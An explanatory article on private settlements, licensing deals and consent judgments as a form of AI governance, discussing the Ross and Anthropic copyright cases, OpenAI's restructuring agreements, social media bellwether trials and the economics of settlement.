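# Private settlements and licensing deals as a form of AI governance

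## What settlements, licences and consent judgments are, and how they differ from law

Private settlements and licensing deals are agreements that end or prevent legal disputes over artificial intelligence, usually before a court or legislature has answered the underlying legal question. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for copying their work. Families have sued chatbot makers over injuries and deaths, and state attorneys general (the chief legal officers of US states) have used their powers to obtain promises from companies. Many of these disputes end in a signed document that sets a price, permitted uses or safety duties. Some legal scholars count such documents as a form of AI governance because other companies may treat the terms as the standard to meet.

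A contract generally binds only the parties to it, but a court ruling can cause an AI company that had no part in the case to lose a similar one. On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on material from Westlaw, the legal database of Thomson Reuters. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) described it as the first ruling of its kind by a US appeals court. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the judges held that copyright protected 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion, and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands must now follow that holding in similar cases,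 and judges elsewhere may follow it if they find it persuasive.

OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a contract about OpenAI's corporate restructuring on 27 October 2025. Under paragraph 23 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the terms "shall apply only to the Parties", so they would not bind a rival planning an identical restructuring. The two sides agreed to take any dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the contract ends only if both consent in writing.

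Precedent is a court decision that later courts must or may follow. The Ross ruling is precedent, unlike the OpenAI contract. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and even an appeals court's ruling binds only in cases with similar facts. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the Third Circuit emphasized that Ross was not a case about generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images, though copyright lawyers expect to test its reasoning in pending suits almost immediately. Precedent is also slow. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation. The appeals court ruled five years after the shutdown, too late to matter to Ross's customers.

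### Five kinds of agreement

The table is ordered roughly from least to most public scrutiny. The order in the middle is debatable because a judge reviews a class settlement, whereas a public official negotiates and signs a non-objection agreement but no judge reviews it.

| Instrument | Who sees the terms | Who approves them | Who can enforce them | Must later courts follow them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
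| Confidential settlement | The parties, their lawyers and insurers | Normally the parties alone | A party, by suing for breach of contract | No |
| Commercial licence | The parties, plus anyone they choose or have to tell | The parties alone | A party, by suing for breach or, if the use exceeds the licence, for infringement | No |
| Class settlement | Anyone, through the court record | A judge, after notice and a hearing | The parties and class members, usually before the same court | No, but it binds class members who did not opt out |
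| Non-objection agreement | Anyone, if the official publishes it | The official and the company | Either signatory, in court | No |
| Consent judgment | Anyone, unless the court seals it | The parties and a judge | The parties, by asking the court to enforce its own order | No, but it binds the parties as a court order |

**Confidential settlements.** A settlement is a contract that ends a legal claim in exchange for money or promises, usually without any admission of fault. In an ordinary lawsuit, the two sides don't need anyone's approval to settle. They tell the court that the case is over, and the public file may contain nothing more than that. Veldman points out in the *California Law Review* that federal judges make no finding on whether the terms are adequate unless the case is a class action. Many states also make an exception for claims by children. Veldman cites a 2017 estimate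 that about 1 percent of civil cases filed in federal court end in a trial. The other 99 percent don't all settle, because judges dismiss many cases or decide them on written arguments, as they did with Ross.

A settlement's value to the defendant lies in the release, which lists the claims the claimant gives up. A release can be broad (everything arising from the dispute, known or unknown) or narrow (the copying of certain books before a certain date). The claimant can still sue over anything outside it. CEPA, a policy institute, noted that the $1.5 billion settlement between book authors and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, does not protect the company against later suits over works it does not cover.

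A commercial licence is permission to use protected material on stated terms, usually for payment. It covers what a company may do next, unlike a release, which deals with what the company has already done. Many agreements contain both. A licence needs no lawsuit, though the threat of one may be the reason for signing. Its terms are an ordinary business secret unless a party announces them or has to disclose them to investors. A licence can also affect people who did not sign it. Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, argues that data deals between businesses sidestep the privacy interests of the individuals whose data changes hands.

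**Class settlements.** Here a few named people settle on behalf of a whole group, most of whom have never spoken to the lawyers. The danger is that the representatives and their lawyers give away the group's claims cheaply and do well for themselves. So under Rule 23(e) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2018) the parties can settle a class's claims "only with the court's approval". The procedure has several steps:

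1. The parties give the judge enough information to tell whether approval is likely.
2. If it is, the judge orders notice to the class members whom the deal would bind. In the usual class action for money, they can opt out and keep their own right to sue, or stay in and object.
3. The judge holds a hearing.
4. The judge may then approve the deal only on finding it "fair, reasonable, and adequate", in the words of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*.

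That phrase used to mean different things in different places because each regional appeals court had its own list of factors. The 2018 amendments added a common set of standards. Judges must consider whether the representatives and their lawyers served the class well, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate and whether the deal treats class members equitably. *Settlement Scrutiny in the Wake of 2018 Amendments to Rule 23(e)* (Lewis, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) reviews how appeals courts use these standards. Guidelines from GW Law say the court should also check that state and federal attorneys general received the timely notice that a 2005 statute requires.

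Some settlements fail this review. In a case against Boeing, a trial judge approved a class settlement, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected it. According to a later opinion excerpted by the legal-research company Alexi, the court objected to how the deal split the money between named and unnamed class members and how it set the lawyers' fees. Judges must approve or reject a settlement as a whole. A 2019 Ninth Circuit opinion, also on Alexi, repeats the rule that courts cannot "delete, modify or substitute certain provisions". The judge decides whether the deal is fair to the class. The judge does not decide at that stage whether training on books is legal, or whether the price suits AI companies that were not part of the deal.

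The Anthropic settlement is therefore not a legal precedent, though commentators often call it one. IPWatchdog's *The AI Training Data Watershed* (2025) said that "this precedent" would accelerate regulatory discussions, and CEPA used the phrase "judicial precedent" for the same case. The settlement may well be a precedent in the everyday sense of an example that others may copy, but no later court has to follow the price or any other term. However, a judge who approves a class settlement also has to find that the group qualifies as a class, and FindLaw's *Settlement Classes As Precedent In Litigation Classes* warns defendants that plaintiffs in other cases may cite that finding when they ask to sue as a class themselves. The finding has no bearing on whether the defendant broke the law.

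Some deals can go ahead only if a public official does not object. In a **non-objection agreement**, the official agrees not to object in return for written promises from the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could oppose OpenAI's restructuring because his office supervises charitable assets and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts and on nothing material changing afterwards. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a similar "Statement of No Objection" on 28 October 2025 after securing commitments from the company. No judge reviewed either arrangement, and no affected group had the right to notice or a hearing that class members have under Rule 23.

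A consent judgment is an agreement between the parties that a court enters as its own order. If a party disobeys it, the court can hold that party in contempt and impose fines until it complies, whereas enforcing an ordinary contract requires a new lawsuit. The judge usually checks that the terms are lawful and reasonable but does not decide whether the defendant did what the plaintiffs alleged. State attorneys general favour this form when they want a company to change a product as well as pay. The largest recent example is Meta's 2026 agreement with dozens of states over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram, which Clausen and Fernandez reported from court records in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026).

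### Fair use and statutory damages

The value of a copyright settlement or licence depends in large part on two pieces of US copyright law, one that determines whether the AI company owes anything and another that determines how much.

Fair use permits some copying without the owner's permission. Congress wrote no list of permitted uses. Judges weigh four factors, which the federal government publishes with the rest of the statute on GovInfo, and the Ross case gives an idea of what each is about:

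- *The purpose and character of the use*, including whether it is commercial. The trial judge held this against Ross because it took the headnotes "to make it easier to develop a competing legal research tool".
- *The nature of the copyrighted work.* Creative work gets more protection than factual work. Headnotes are fairly low in creativity, as Jahner noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026), and novels are not, which is one reason the case may not carry over to suits by authors.
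- *The amount used*, in relation to the work as a whole. Companies that train on books generally copy all of each book.
- *The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.* Ross wanted to sell lawyers an alternative to Westlaw.

Courts tend to give the first and fourth factors the most weight, according to the copyright casebook from CALI, a publisher of legal teaching materials. The fourth is the most contested in the AI cases because people disagree about what counts as market harm. A substitute product that takes sales from the original clearly counts. Copyright owners also argue that they are harmed when an AI company uses their work without paying, because a market for paid permission exists. The standard reply is that this is circular, since an owner can lose a fee only if the law required one. But each licence an AI company signs makes the owners' argument easier to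 make, so a private deal can affect a legal question that its signatories never took to court.

If a fair use defence fails, the owner can ask for actual losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages, as Sprigman (2022) explains. The owner doesn't have to prove any loss to receive statutory damages. Under the U.S. Code (2024), the award is between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, "as the court considers just", and up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. If the infringer had no reason to believe they were infringing, the court can reduce the award to as little as $200.

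Lawmakers did not have AI training in mind when they set these amounts. A company that infringed the copyright in 100,000 books would ordinarily face at least $75 million in damages, and up to $15 billion if the infringement was wilful. This range applies regardless of how many sales the authors lost, even if they lost none.

### The claim that settlements have become a regulatory system

In *The Pay-to-Train Paradigm* (2026), Kevin Afiesh argues that private settlements shape the law of generative AI and copyright more than courts or legislators do. On this account, most disputes end in settlements that impose licensing fees, content restrictions and compliance requirements. Together, these terms form a "shadow regulatory system" that governs how AI companies get and use training data. This system favours copyright holders and the dominant AI developers and disadvantages smaller AI companies.

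Several parts of this are claims of fact, and they are not equally easy to check.

Counting cases can test the claim that most disputes settle, but the result depends on which cases are included. Copyright owners have filed dozens of suits over AI training, and those still pending are not evidence for or against the claim. Researchers can also check what the agreements require, but only when someone has published them. Companies presumably have reasons for keeping the others private, and if those agreements have different terms, the published ones are a misleading sample.

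It's harder to check whether settlements "overwhelmingly favor copyright holders", because that depends on what the owners would have won in court. Fair use is unsettled, so they could have won anything from nothing to the enormous sums above. A payment of $3,000 per book could therefore be much more or much less than a court would have awarded.

The claim about small companies is plausible. UNC Law makes the same point about the Anthropic settlement, that only the largest technology companies and well-funded start-ups could pay billions of dollars. Testing the claim would require evidence of who has managed to buy licences, what they paid, and who gave up. Ross, a small company, complicates the claim because it says the cost of fighting in court drove it out of business. Fewer settlements and more litigation might not be better for start-ups.

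Regulation applies to people who never agreed to it, and a contract doesn't. Whether settlements amount to a "shadow regulatory system" therefore depends mostly on what happens to non-parties, meaning those who neither signed an agreement nor had anyone representing them when it was made. The description is fair if other AI companies change what they do because of terms they never accepted; otherwise, there are only many separate settlements.

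Afiesh's statement that copyright holders dictate terms "while avoiding judicial and legislative oversight" is too strong as a general claim. It fits confidential settlements and most licences, but it fits class settlements poorly because a judge has to approve them. Nguyen and Porter see that mix of private bargaining and judicial oversight as an advantage, and think class settlements may offer the best route to a licensing system that protects creators. Like Afiesh, they think settlements can build such a system. They also worry that it could restrict access to knowledge and pay creators only token sums, but they still want it built.

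The words "private" and "hidden" can also mislead. The Anthropic settlement is private because authors and a company negotiated it, but its terms are on the public record because it needed court approval. Most settlements, as Dowers notes in the *University of Miami Law Review*, "slip quietly into obscurity". The OpenAI agreements are hardly private. Bonta entered into California's agreement on behalf of the People of the State of California, and his office published the full text. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Court rulings are not always public at first. The Third Circuit filed its opinion in the Ross case, the first appellate precedent on AI training, under seal, and it remained sealed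 for a day.

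## How often AI disputes settle, and why the parties prefer it

Most copyright suits against AI companies in the United States are still pending. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map from the case-tracking website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows 139 suits as of 31 August 2026. Only two carry the label "settled": the authors' class action against Anthropic and a suit against ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Two more, brought by three big record companies against the music generators Suno and Udio, have settled in part. One of the companies has settled with Suno and two with Udio. Plaintiffs have dropped at least five other suits, and a judge has dismissed one. About 130 remain open, including a few on hold or on appeal.

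Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI suits in November, and Guo (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026*, reported others in October, so the total in early December is at least 147 and probably higher. According to *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*, a review by the Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, there were around 30 suits at the end of 2024 and just over 70 a year later. About half the suits on the August map were therefore less than nine months old, which is early for a federal case to end in any way.

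Decisions on the main question, whether training is fair use, are about as rare as settlements. In July, University of Utah law professor Contreras (2026) listed three. Ross lost, and later lost on appeal too. Anthropic won on training but lost on its library of pirated books. Meta won against a group of authors, though Contreras attributes that to "poor lawyering" on the authors' side.

Afiesh's claim that most disputes end in private settlement is wrong by a wide margin if "disputes" means suits filed. Of 139 suits, four settled fully or partially, which is under 3 percent. Some of the five dropped suits may also have ended in private deals, but counting all five as settlements raises the figure to only about 6 percent.

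The claim is more plausible if it covers only suits that have ended. About eight had ended by the end of August, counting the two settlements, the five dropped suits and the one dismissal. Settlements would be the majority if at least three of the five dropped suits ended in a deal, which is possible, but nobody outside those cases can check. The map also omits a confidential settlement that the Copyright Alliance mentions, in Planner 5D's suit against Facebook.

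There are two other problems with counting suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) counts every case filed, even if a court later combines it with others, so one deal could remove a dozen entries. And a publisher that complains to an AI company and gets a licence without suing never appears on a court docket. If Afiesh's claim includes those disputes, it may be true, but it can't be confirmed from a tracker. A narrower, more defensible claim is that settlement ended the largest AI copyright case to finish so far, while most of the others go on.

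### The range in which both sides gain

Economists of law have long explained settlement with a simple model. Suppose a claimant has a chance *p* of winning an award *J*, and finishing the case would cost the claimant *c₁* and the defendant *c₂*. The claimant expects to gain *pJ − c₁* by continuing, so it does better by accepting any offer above that. The defendant expects to lose *pJ + c₂*, so it does better by paying anything less. The gap between the two figures is *c₁ + c₂*, the costs both sides save by settling. With a 40 percent chance of a $100 million award and costs of $5 million each, any payment between $35 million and $45 million leaves both better off.

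That range exists whenever the two sides agree on the likely result and care only about the money in this case, but often they don't agree. If the claimant in the example thinks the chance of winning is 60 percent, it will want at least $55 million, while the defendant still won't go above $45 million. They will then keep litigating, and at least one of them has misjudged the odds.

Besides paying lawyers, a defendant that goes to court may have to disclose confidential material. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns AI companies that an opponent in court can demand their training datasets, model architectures and algorithms, and that judges have shown limited sympathy for objections. In one case OpenAI had to hand over a contested dataset, although the judge kept it under seal. Goodwin is recommending private arbitration, a service it presumably sells, but the risk of disclosure is also a reason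 to settle, and in the model it raises *c₂*, the defendant's costs.

If a company faces dozens of suits, losing one could also cost it more in the others. Call that extra loss *L*. The company loses this case with probability *p*, so the most it would pay to settle rises to *pJ + c₂ + pL*. If *L* is $200 million, the maximum in the example rises from $45 million to $125 million. The claimant's minimum stays at $35 million, assuming the claimant has no stake in the other cases. The risk of a bad precedent therefore widens the range of possible settlements, and a claimant who understands this can ask for much more than the claim alone is worth.

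But a win can also save the company an amount *G* in other cases. Settling gives up the *1 − p* chance of that saving, so the company's maximum becomes *pJ + c₂ + pL − (1 − p)G*. The table continues the example with *L* and *G* both at $200 million.

| Chance that the claimant wins | Claimant's minimum | Defendant's maximum, this case alone | After adding the risk of a bad precedent | After also subtracting the hope of a good one |
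|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $35m | $45m | $125m | $5m |
| 60% | $55m | $65m | $185m | $105m |

In the 40 percent case, the company won't pay the claimant's minimum once it counts the value of a win, so there is no deal. In the 60 percent case, the most the company would pay is well above the claimant's minimum, so a deal is possible. A company with many similar cases has reason to settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, even if the stakes in each are identical.

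Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* argues that courts are becoming less generous about fair use, and that AI developers may therefore negotiate instead of litigating. In the simplest model, a higher chance that the claimant wins (*p*) raises the least the claimant will accept and the most the defendant will pay by the same amount, so settlements become more expensive but no more likely. The prediction holds once precedent matters, because the defendant's maximum then rises faster than the claimant's minimum.

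Both *L* and *G* are very uncertain. Most of a precedent's value depends on what an appeals court might do years later. Nobody outside the companies knows what figures they use, if any.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

By August 2025 Anthropic was in an unusually weak position. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Settlement Unlikely to Spur Wave of AI Copyright Deals* (2025) listed the reasons: the authors had a piracy claim, the judge had decided that the illegal downloads were probably not fair use, and he had approved a huge class with a trial only months away. Anthropic said it was under great pressure to settle because the class included millions of pirated books and damages could reach $1 trillion. At $150,000 a work, that is about 6.7 million works.

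The number of works that qualified for payment under the settlement was far smaller than the number Anthropic downloaded. The Copyright Alliance puts it at 482,460, and the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) gives "more than 482,000", so the usual round figure of 480,000 is about right. Dividing $1.5 billion by 482,460 gives $3,109 per work, before any deductions.

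Statutory damages on the same list could have come to very different totals:

- $0.36 billion at $750 a work
- $14.5 billion at $30,000
- $72.4 billion at $150,000, if the infringement was wilful

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum award and 2 percent of the maximum. Settling for $1.5 billion could make sense even if the company thought a catastrophic award was unlikely. Suppose it was certain to lose on piracy and thought the jury would probably choose the minimum. An 8 percent chance of $30,000 a work instead, or a 1.6 percent chance of $150,000, would be enough to raise the expected award to $1.5 billion. This calculation leaves out legal costs and the fact that a company can't survive some losses, which makes most managers willing to pay more than the expected award to avoid them.

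The authors had reasons to settle for much less than $72 billion. They could not have collected more than Anthropic had. An appeals court might have cut a very large award or broken up the class, and any appeal would have delayed payment.

Settling also let both sides avoid the risk of a bad precedent. Anthropic had a ruling that training on books was fair use, which the authors could have challenged on appeal. The settlement left that ruling in place, though only as the view of one trial judge, and the authors avoided the risk of an appeals court agreeing with him. *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (2026) describes a strategy of "procedural market-making", in which copyright owners join a collective settlement partly to strengthen the licensing-market argument in later cases. If this is right, the minimum the authors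 would accept was lower than *pJ − c₁*, because the settlement was worth something to them beyond the cash. It is hard to know how many of them thought this way, since a payment of around $3,000 a book is enough of a motive for many people.

### Companies that fight on

Plaintiffs could not easily put other companies in Anthropic's position, and lawyers Bloomberg Law interviewed at the time expected them to need several more wins before other companies felt the same pressure. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara, said that Microsoft and Meta could "withstand practically anything" in damages, though they would prefer not to. He thought OpenAI was in "the hardest position to strike settlements". It faced a dozen cases from authors and news publishers with different claims, and only some were proposed class actions. Because settling with one newspaper does not prevent another from pursuing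 its own claims, OpenAI could pay a lot for settlements and still face the ruling it was trying to avoid.

OpenAI has much to gain from winning in court. In November 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) put the number of works that publishers assert against OpenAI at 10.8 million, more than 20 times the number on the Anthropic list. At the minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to $8.1 billion. The real minimum may be lower, because the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and a court might decide that this covers the articles in a newspaper. A ruling that OpenAI's use was fair could remove most of that exposure and weaken the case for paying for training data in future.

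The parties had reportedly been in settlement talks in 2025. Yet in September 2026 they asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Under the model, a defendant would be expected to seek a ruling if it rates its chances well and has many similar cases. But both sides might also seek one if they simply disagree about who will win, and the public record can't separate the two explanations.

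Settling can also attract new claims, which the formula leaves out. In March 2026 the publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books, which had opted out of the Anthropic settlement, sued Anthropic together with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple, xAI, Perplexity and Nvidia. According to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026), it was the second suit from those who had opted out. The number of AI copyright suits roughly doubled in the eight months after the end of 2025. A $1.5 billion settlement gives other rightsholders a reason to sue, but it can't explain all of that growth, since the count had also more than doubled in 2025 and the deal came late in that year.

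### Repeat players and the social media trials

"Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974), by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, explains why a company might choose its cases with future rulings in mind. It divides litigants into "one-shotters", such as a person injured in a car crash, and "repeat players", such as the insurer on the other side. Repeat players have specialist lawyers and experience of similar cases, and they can accept losing some cases if they do well overall. They can also "play for rules" by settling cases likely to produce bad rulings for them and taking to judgment those likely to produce good ones. The injured person usually has no reason to refuse a settlement, because a helpful precedent is worth little to someone who will never sue again. Galanter argued that, over time, decided cases come to favour repeat players, even if every judge is fair.

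Galanter's theory fits AI copyright only partly, because many of the claimants are repeat players themselves. Universal Music sued both Suno and Udio, and The New York Times has sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. An individual novelist is a one-shotter, but Galanter thought one-shotters could close the gap with repeat players by organising, and a class action with experienced lawyers is one way to organise.

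Injury claims fit the model better. The best recent evidence comes from suits over whether social media harms children, which are further along than the suits against chatbot makers. Thousands of people and school districts have sued, too many to try one by one, so courts have scheduled bellwether trials, which test one or a few cases and are meant to guide the resolution of many similar ones. A bellwether verdict shows both sides how a jury reacts to the evidence and what damages it might award. The award in a bellwether may be small, but *L* and *G* are very large.

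A 19-year-old known by the initials K.G.M. brought the first of these cases to reach a jury, in Los Angeles, against Snap, TikTok, Meta and YouTube. She said the platforms' design had addicted her from an early age and worsened her depression and suicidal thoughts. Snap settled about a week before jury selection in January 2026, and TikTok settled just before the trial began, as the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) reported. Neither disclosed the terms. Meta and YouTube went to trial, and TikTok remained a defendant in the other injury cases.

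The two companies' settlements got them out of one trial but not the rest of the litigation. The jury still gave a verdict on the same kind of claim, but the companies avoided having a jury examine their own documents and set damages for their own conduct. The remaining defendants presumably either valued a possible win more highly or were asked for more than they were willing to pay, but the settlement terms are secret, so it is impossible to tell which.

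In May 2026 Meta joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling the first federal bellwether case brought by a school district, whose trial had been due to begin in June. This time no defendant was left to go to trial. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, said the defendants had picked this case to go first among hundreds. Its director, Sacha Haworth, saw the settlement as a sign of how much evidence there was against them.

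Haworth's reading is one explanation, but a defendant with a fairly strong case might also settle if losing would raise the price of hundreds of other claims. Still, the choice of case gives Haworth's reading some support. The defendants are unlikely to have chosen to begin with a school district they expected to lose to, and a win would have helped them against all the others. If they originally planned to litigate for a favorable rule, they changed their minds before June, perhaps because of the evidence, the experience of the earlier trial, or a low demand from the district.

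The settlement postponed the information the trial would have produced. The next federal trial of a school district's claims, brought by the Tucson Unified School District, was set for January 2027. Delay helps a defendant if other claimants run short of money or patience. But a defendant can't delay forever, because courts can keep scheduling trials and each new claimant can ask for more. Meta's large settlement with the states later in 2026 shows that keeping one case from a jury does not remove the pressure from the rest.

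The claimants' lawyers often represent many families or districts and might want a verdict that helps all of them. But under the ethics rules for US lawyers, the client decides whether to settle and can accept a good offer even if the lawyer would prefer a verdict.

### What the decided cases can tell us

If parties choose which cases reach judgment, the judgments are a poor sample of all disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in "The Selection of Disputes for Litigation" (1984). When the facts and law clearly favour one side, both sides can see this and they settle. The remaining cases are close ones, where small errors in judging the odds can make each side too optimistic. Under their assumptions, as those errors get smaller, claimants' success rate at trial moves towards 50 percent, regardless of how many of the original claims had merit.

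The 50 percent result requires the two sides to have equal stakes. Priest and Klein recognised that a defendant worried about future cases has more to lose than the claimant. Such a defendant will settle more of the cases it might lose, so it will win more than half of those that remain. Galanter made the same point with a different argument.

We can't infer from the early AI copyright rulings how the settled claims would have gone. The three fair use decisions that Contreras lists, one win for each side and one split, look like the even record that Priest and Klein predict. But three cases are too few for that to mean much, and none was a jury trial. If AI companies had first paid off the owners with the strongest claims, a later run of victories for the companies would be weak evidence that most training is lawful.

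There can also be too few public rulings. In "Adjudication as a Private Good" (1979), William Landes and Richard Posner pointed out that a court ends a dispute, which mainly benefits the parties, and may also produce a precedent, which benefits anyone who later wants to know the law. The parties pay much of the cost of a precedent but can't charge later users for it. Economists call such a thing a public good, and private bargaining will generally supply too little of it. Landes and Posner were writing about private judges, who have little reason to publish opinions that help strangers, but the argument also applies to settlement.

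Legal uncertainty partly corrects itself. When the law is unclear, the parties are more likely to disagree about who would win, so more of them litigate, and their cases produce the missing precedents. The growing number of AI copyright suits looks a bit like this process. A large company that hopes for a favorable precedent is also willing to pay for the litigation, which solves the shortage of precedents but gives that company a say in which questions reach a court.

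The Anthropic case settled before an appeals court could decide whether downloading books, storing them and training on them should be judged as separate acts, as the trial judge had done. Bloomberg Law's *An Anthropic Deal Won't Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* explains that case law supports both that approach and looking only at the ultimate purpose, which was to train a model. Under the second approach, Anthropic might have owed nothing. An appeal could have resolved the question for the whole Ninth Circuit. The commentary predicts that other cases will bring it before appeals courts, so the settlement has probably delayed an answer rather than prevented one.

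### Fiss's case against settlement

Owen Fiss of Yale thought going without a ruling was more serious than this suggests. His essay "Against Settlement" (1984) compared settlement to plea bargaining and said it should be "neither encouraged nor praised". A poorer party may accept too little because it needs money now or can't afford to find out what the claim is worth. The people who sign for an organisation or a large group may not have its real consent. And a judge who later has to enforce or change the agreement has no trial record to work from.

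Fiss's main argument was that a judge's job is to interpret and give force to the values in the Constitution and statutes, and that making peace between two parties is secondary. When the parties settle, the court loses the chance to do that job, and the dispute may end without a just result.

Critics have replied on several fronts:

- Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer, in "For Reconciliation" (1985), denied that justice comes only from the state. People can sometimes do justice to each other directly, and a lawsuit may be a poor way to do it.
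- Carrie Menkel-Meadow, in "Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?" (1995), argued that a dispute belongs first to the people in it. They can agree on things a court would not order, and it is unfair to make them carry the cost and risk of a trial for the benefit of the public. She defended settlement only "in some cases".
- Inequality doesn't disappear in the courtroom. Galanter's repeat players have most of their advantages at trial too, so a poor claimant who refuses to settle may simply lose later.

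The replies are stronger on the individual claimant's interests than on the public's. It would be harsh to tell a novelist to turn down $3,000 a book, or K.G.M. to refuse an offer, so that lawyers could have a clearer rule. But Menkel-Meadow's point shows only that the parties shouldn't have to bear the burden of creating precedents, which someone must still bear.

Unlike Fiss, some scholars favour settlement in AI copyright disputes. Nguyen and Porter prefer class settlements partly because they fear that a court might accept the companies' fair use defence, which they say "would swallow copyright law". But a court that ruled for the companies on fair use would also be interpreting a statute, which is the kind of public act Fiss wanted courts to perform. Preferring settlement because a court may give the wrong answer is different from thinking that the answer doesn't matter.

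Fiss's objection matters less in practice when many similar cases remain. About 130 copyright suits are open, so one settlement rarely decides whether a question reaches a judge. The danger is greater in a field with only a few well-funded claimants, where a company can afford to settle with each before any court rules.

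## The authors' class settlement with Anthropic, step by step

The court record of *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' class action, shows what a judge's review adds to a privately negotiated deal.

### The June 2025 ruling

The thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024 over its use of their books to train language models. Anthropic denied liability and pleaded fair use. Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, set a jury trial for 1 December 2025.

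The case came to depend less on training than on how Anthropic had obtained the books. According to the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), filed by the authors' law firms, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, Anthropic disclosed two of its sources only just before the main briefs. These were Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), both online collections of pirated books. Alsup wrote in the *Order on Fair Use* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen in June 2021. The company downloaded at least two million more from PiLiMi in July 2022, and it knew both times that the copies were pirated.

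In that order, dated 23 June 2025, Alsup ruled separately on three things Anthropic had done:

- *Training models on books* was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative", as Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) reported, meaning that the copying served a very different purpose from the original books.
- *Buying print books and scanning them* into a digital library was also fair use, according to Chauvet and Mottahed (2025), in *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models*.
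- *Building a permanent library from pirated copies* was not fair use, and that claim would go to trial.

Courts had sometimes allowed companies to copy a whole video game as a step towards making a compatible product. Alsup thought those cases did not help Anthropic. As Loeb & Loeb (2025) explained, those companies had bought the cartridges they copied and made further copies only to learn how the games worked. Anthropic had no authorised copy to start from. It also did not put the full texts straight into training, and it kept some that it never used for training.

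### Class certification and the deal

On 17 July 2025 Alsup let the three writers sue on behalf of everyone who owned the reproduction rights in a qualifying book from either library. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, an ASIN. Its copyright also had to be registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The timing mattered because US law generally allows statutory damages only when the owner registered in time. Publishers Weekly (2025) noted that Alsup defined the class by ownership rather than authorship, which gave publishers a share of any settlement.

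Anthropic tried to appeal both rulings before the trial. It asked Alsup for permission to appeal the fair use decision, petitioned the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, and asked both courts to pause the case. Alsup refused the pause on 11 August, saying a jury might still find facts "vindicating it completely". The other requests were still pending when the case settled.

The two sides had tried mediation around the end of May, before either ruling, and failed. In August, after both rulings, they tried again with a second mediator, the former federal judge Layn Phillips, and signed a binding term sheet on 25 August. This timing fits the model of settlement above, because the fair use ruling made Anthropic more likely to lose on piracy and certification multiplied the amount it would lose.

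### The terms

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest. It owed $300 million five business days after preliminary approval and another $300 million five business days after final approval. Two further payments of $450 million each were due by 25 September 2026 and 25 September 2027, or earlier if Anthropic completed qualifying rounds of financing.

Unclaimed money does not go back to Anthropic. The price covered up to 500,000 works at about $3,000 each, and Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each work above that. The final works list has 482,460 entries. Class counsel noted that Anthropic could have added some 17,000 works at no extra cost but did not, and took this as a sign that the list was complete. This is decent evidence, since each added work would have protected Anthropic from one more claim.

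Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* explains that the list is much shorter than the seven million downloads because it contains only works that meet the class definition. Copyright owners of other books get nothing from the settlement but can still sue.

Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them, and certify in writing that it has done so. The deadline is 30 days after final judgment, or later if a court requires the company to preserve the files as evidence. Because other suits are pending, the delay may be long. Anthropic does not have to delete or retrain any model.

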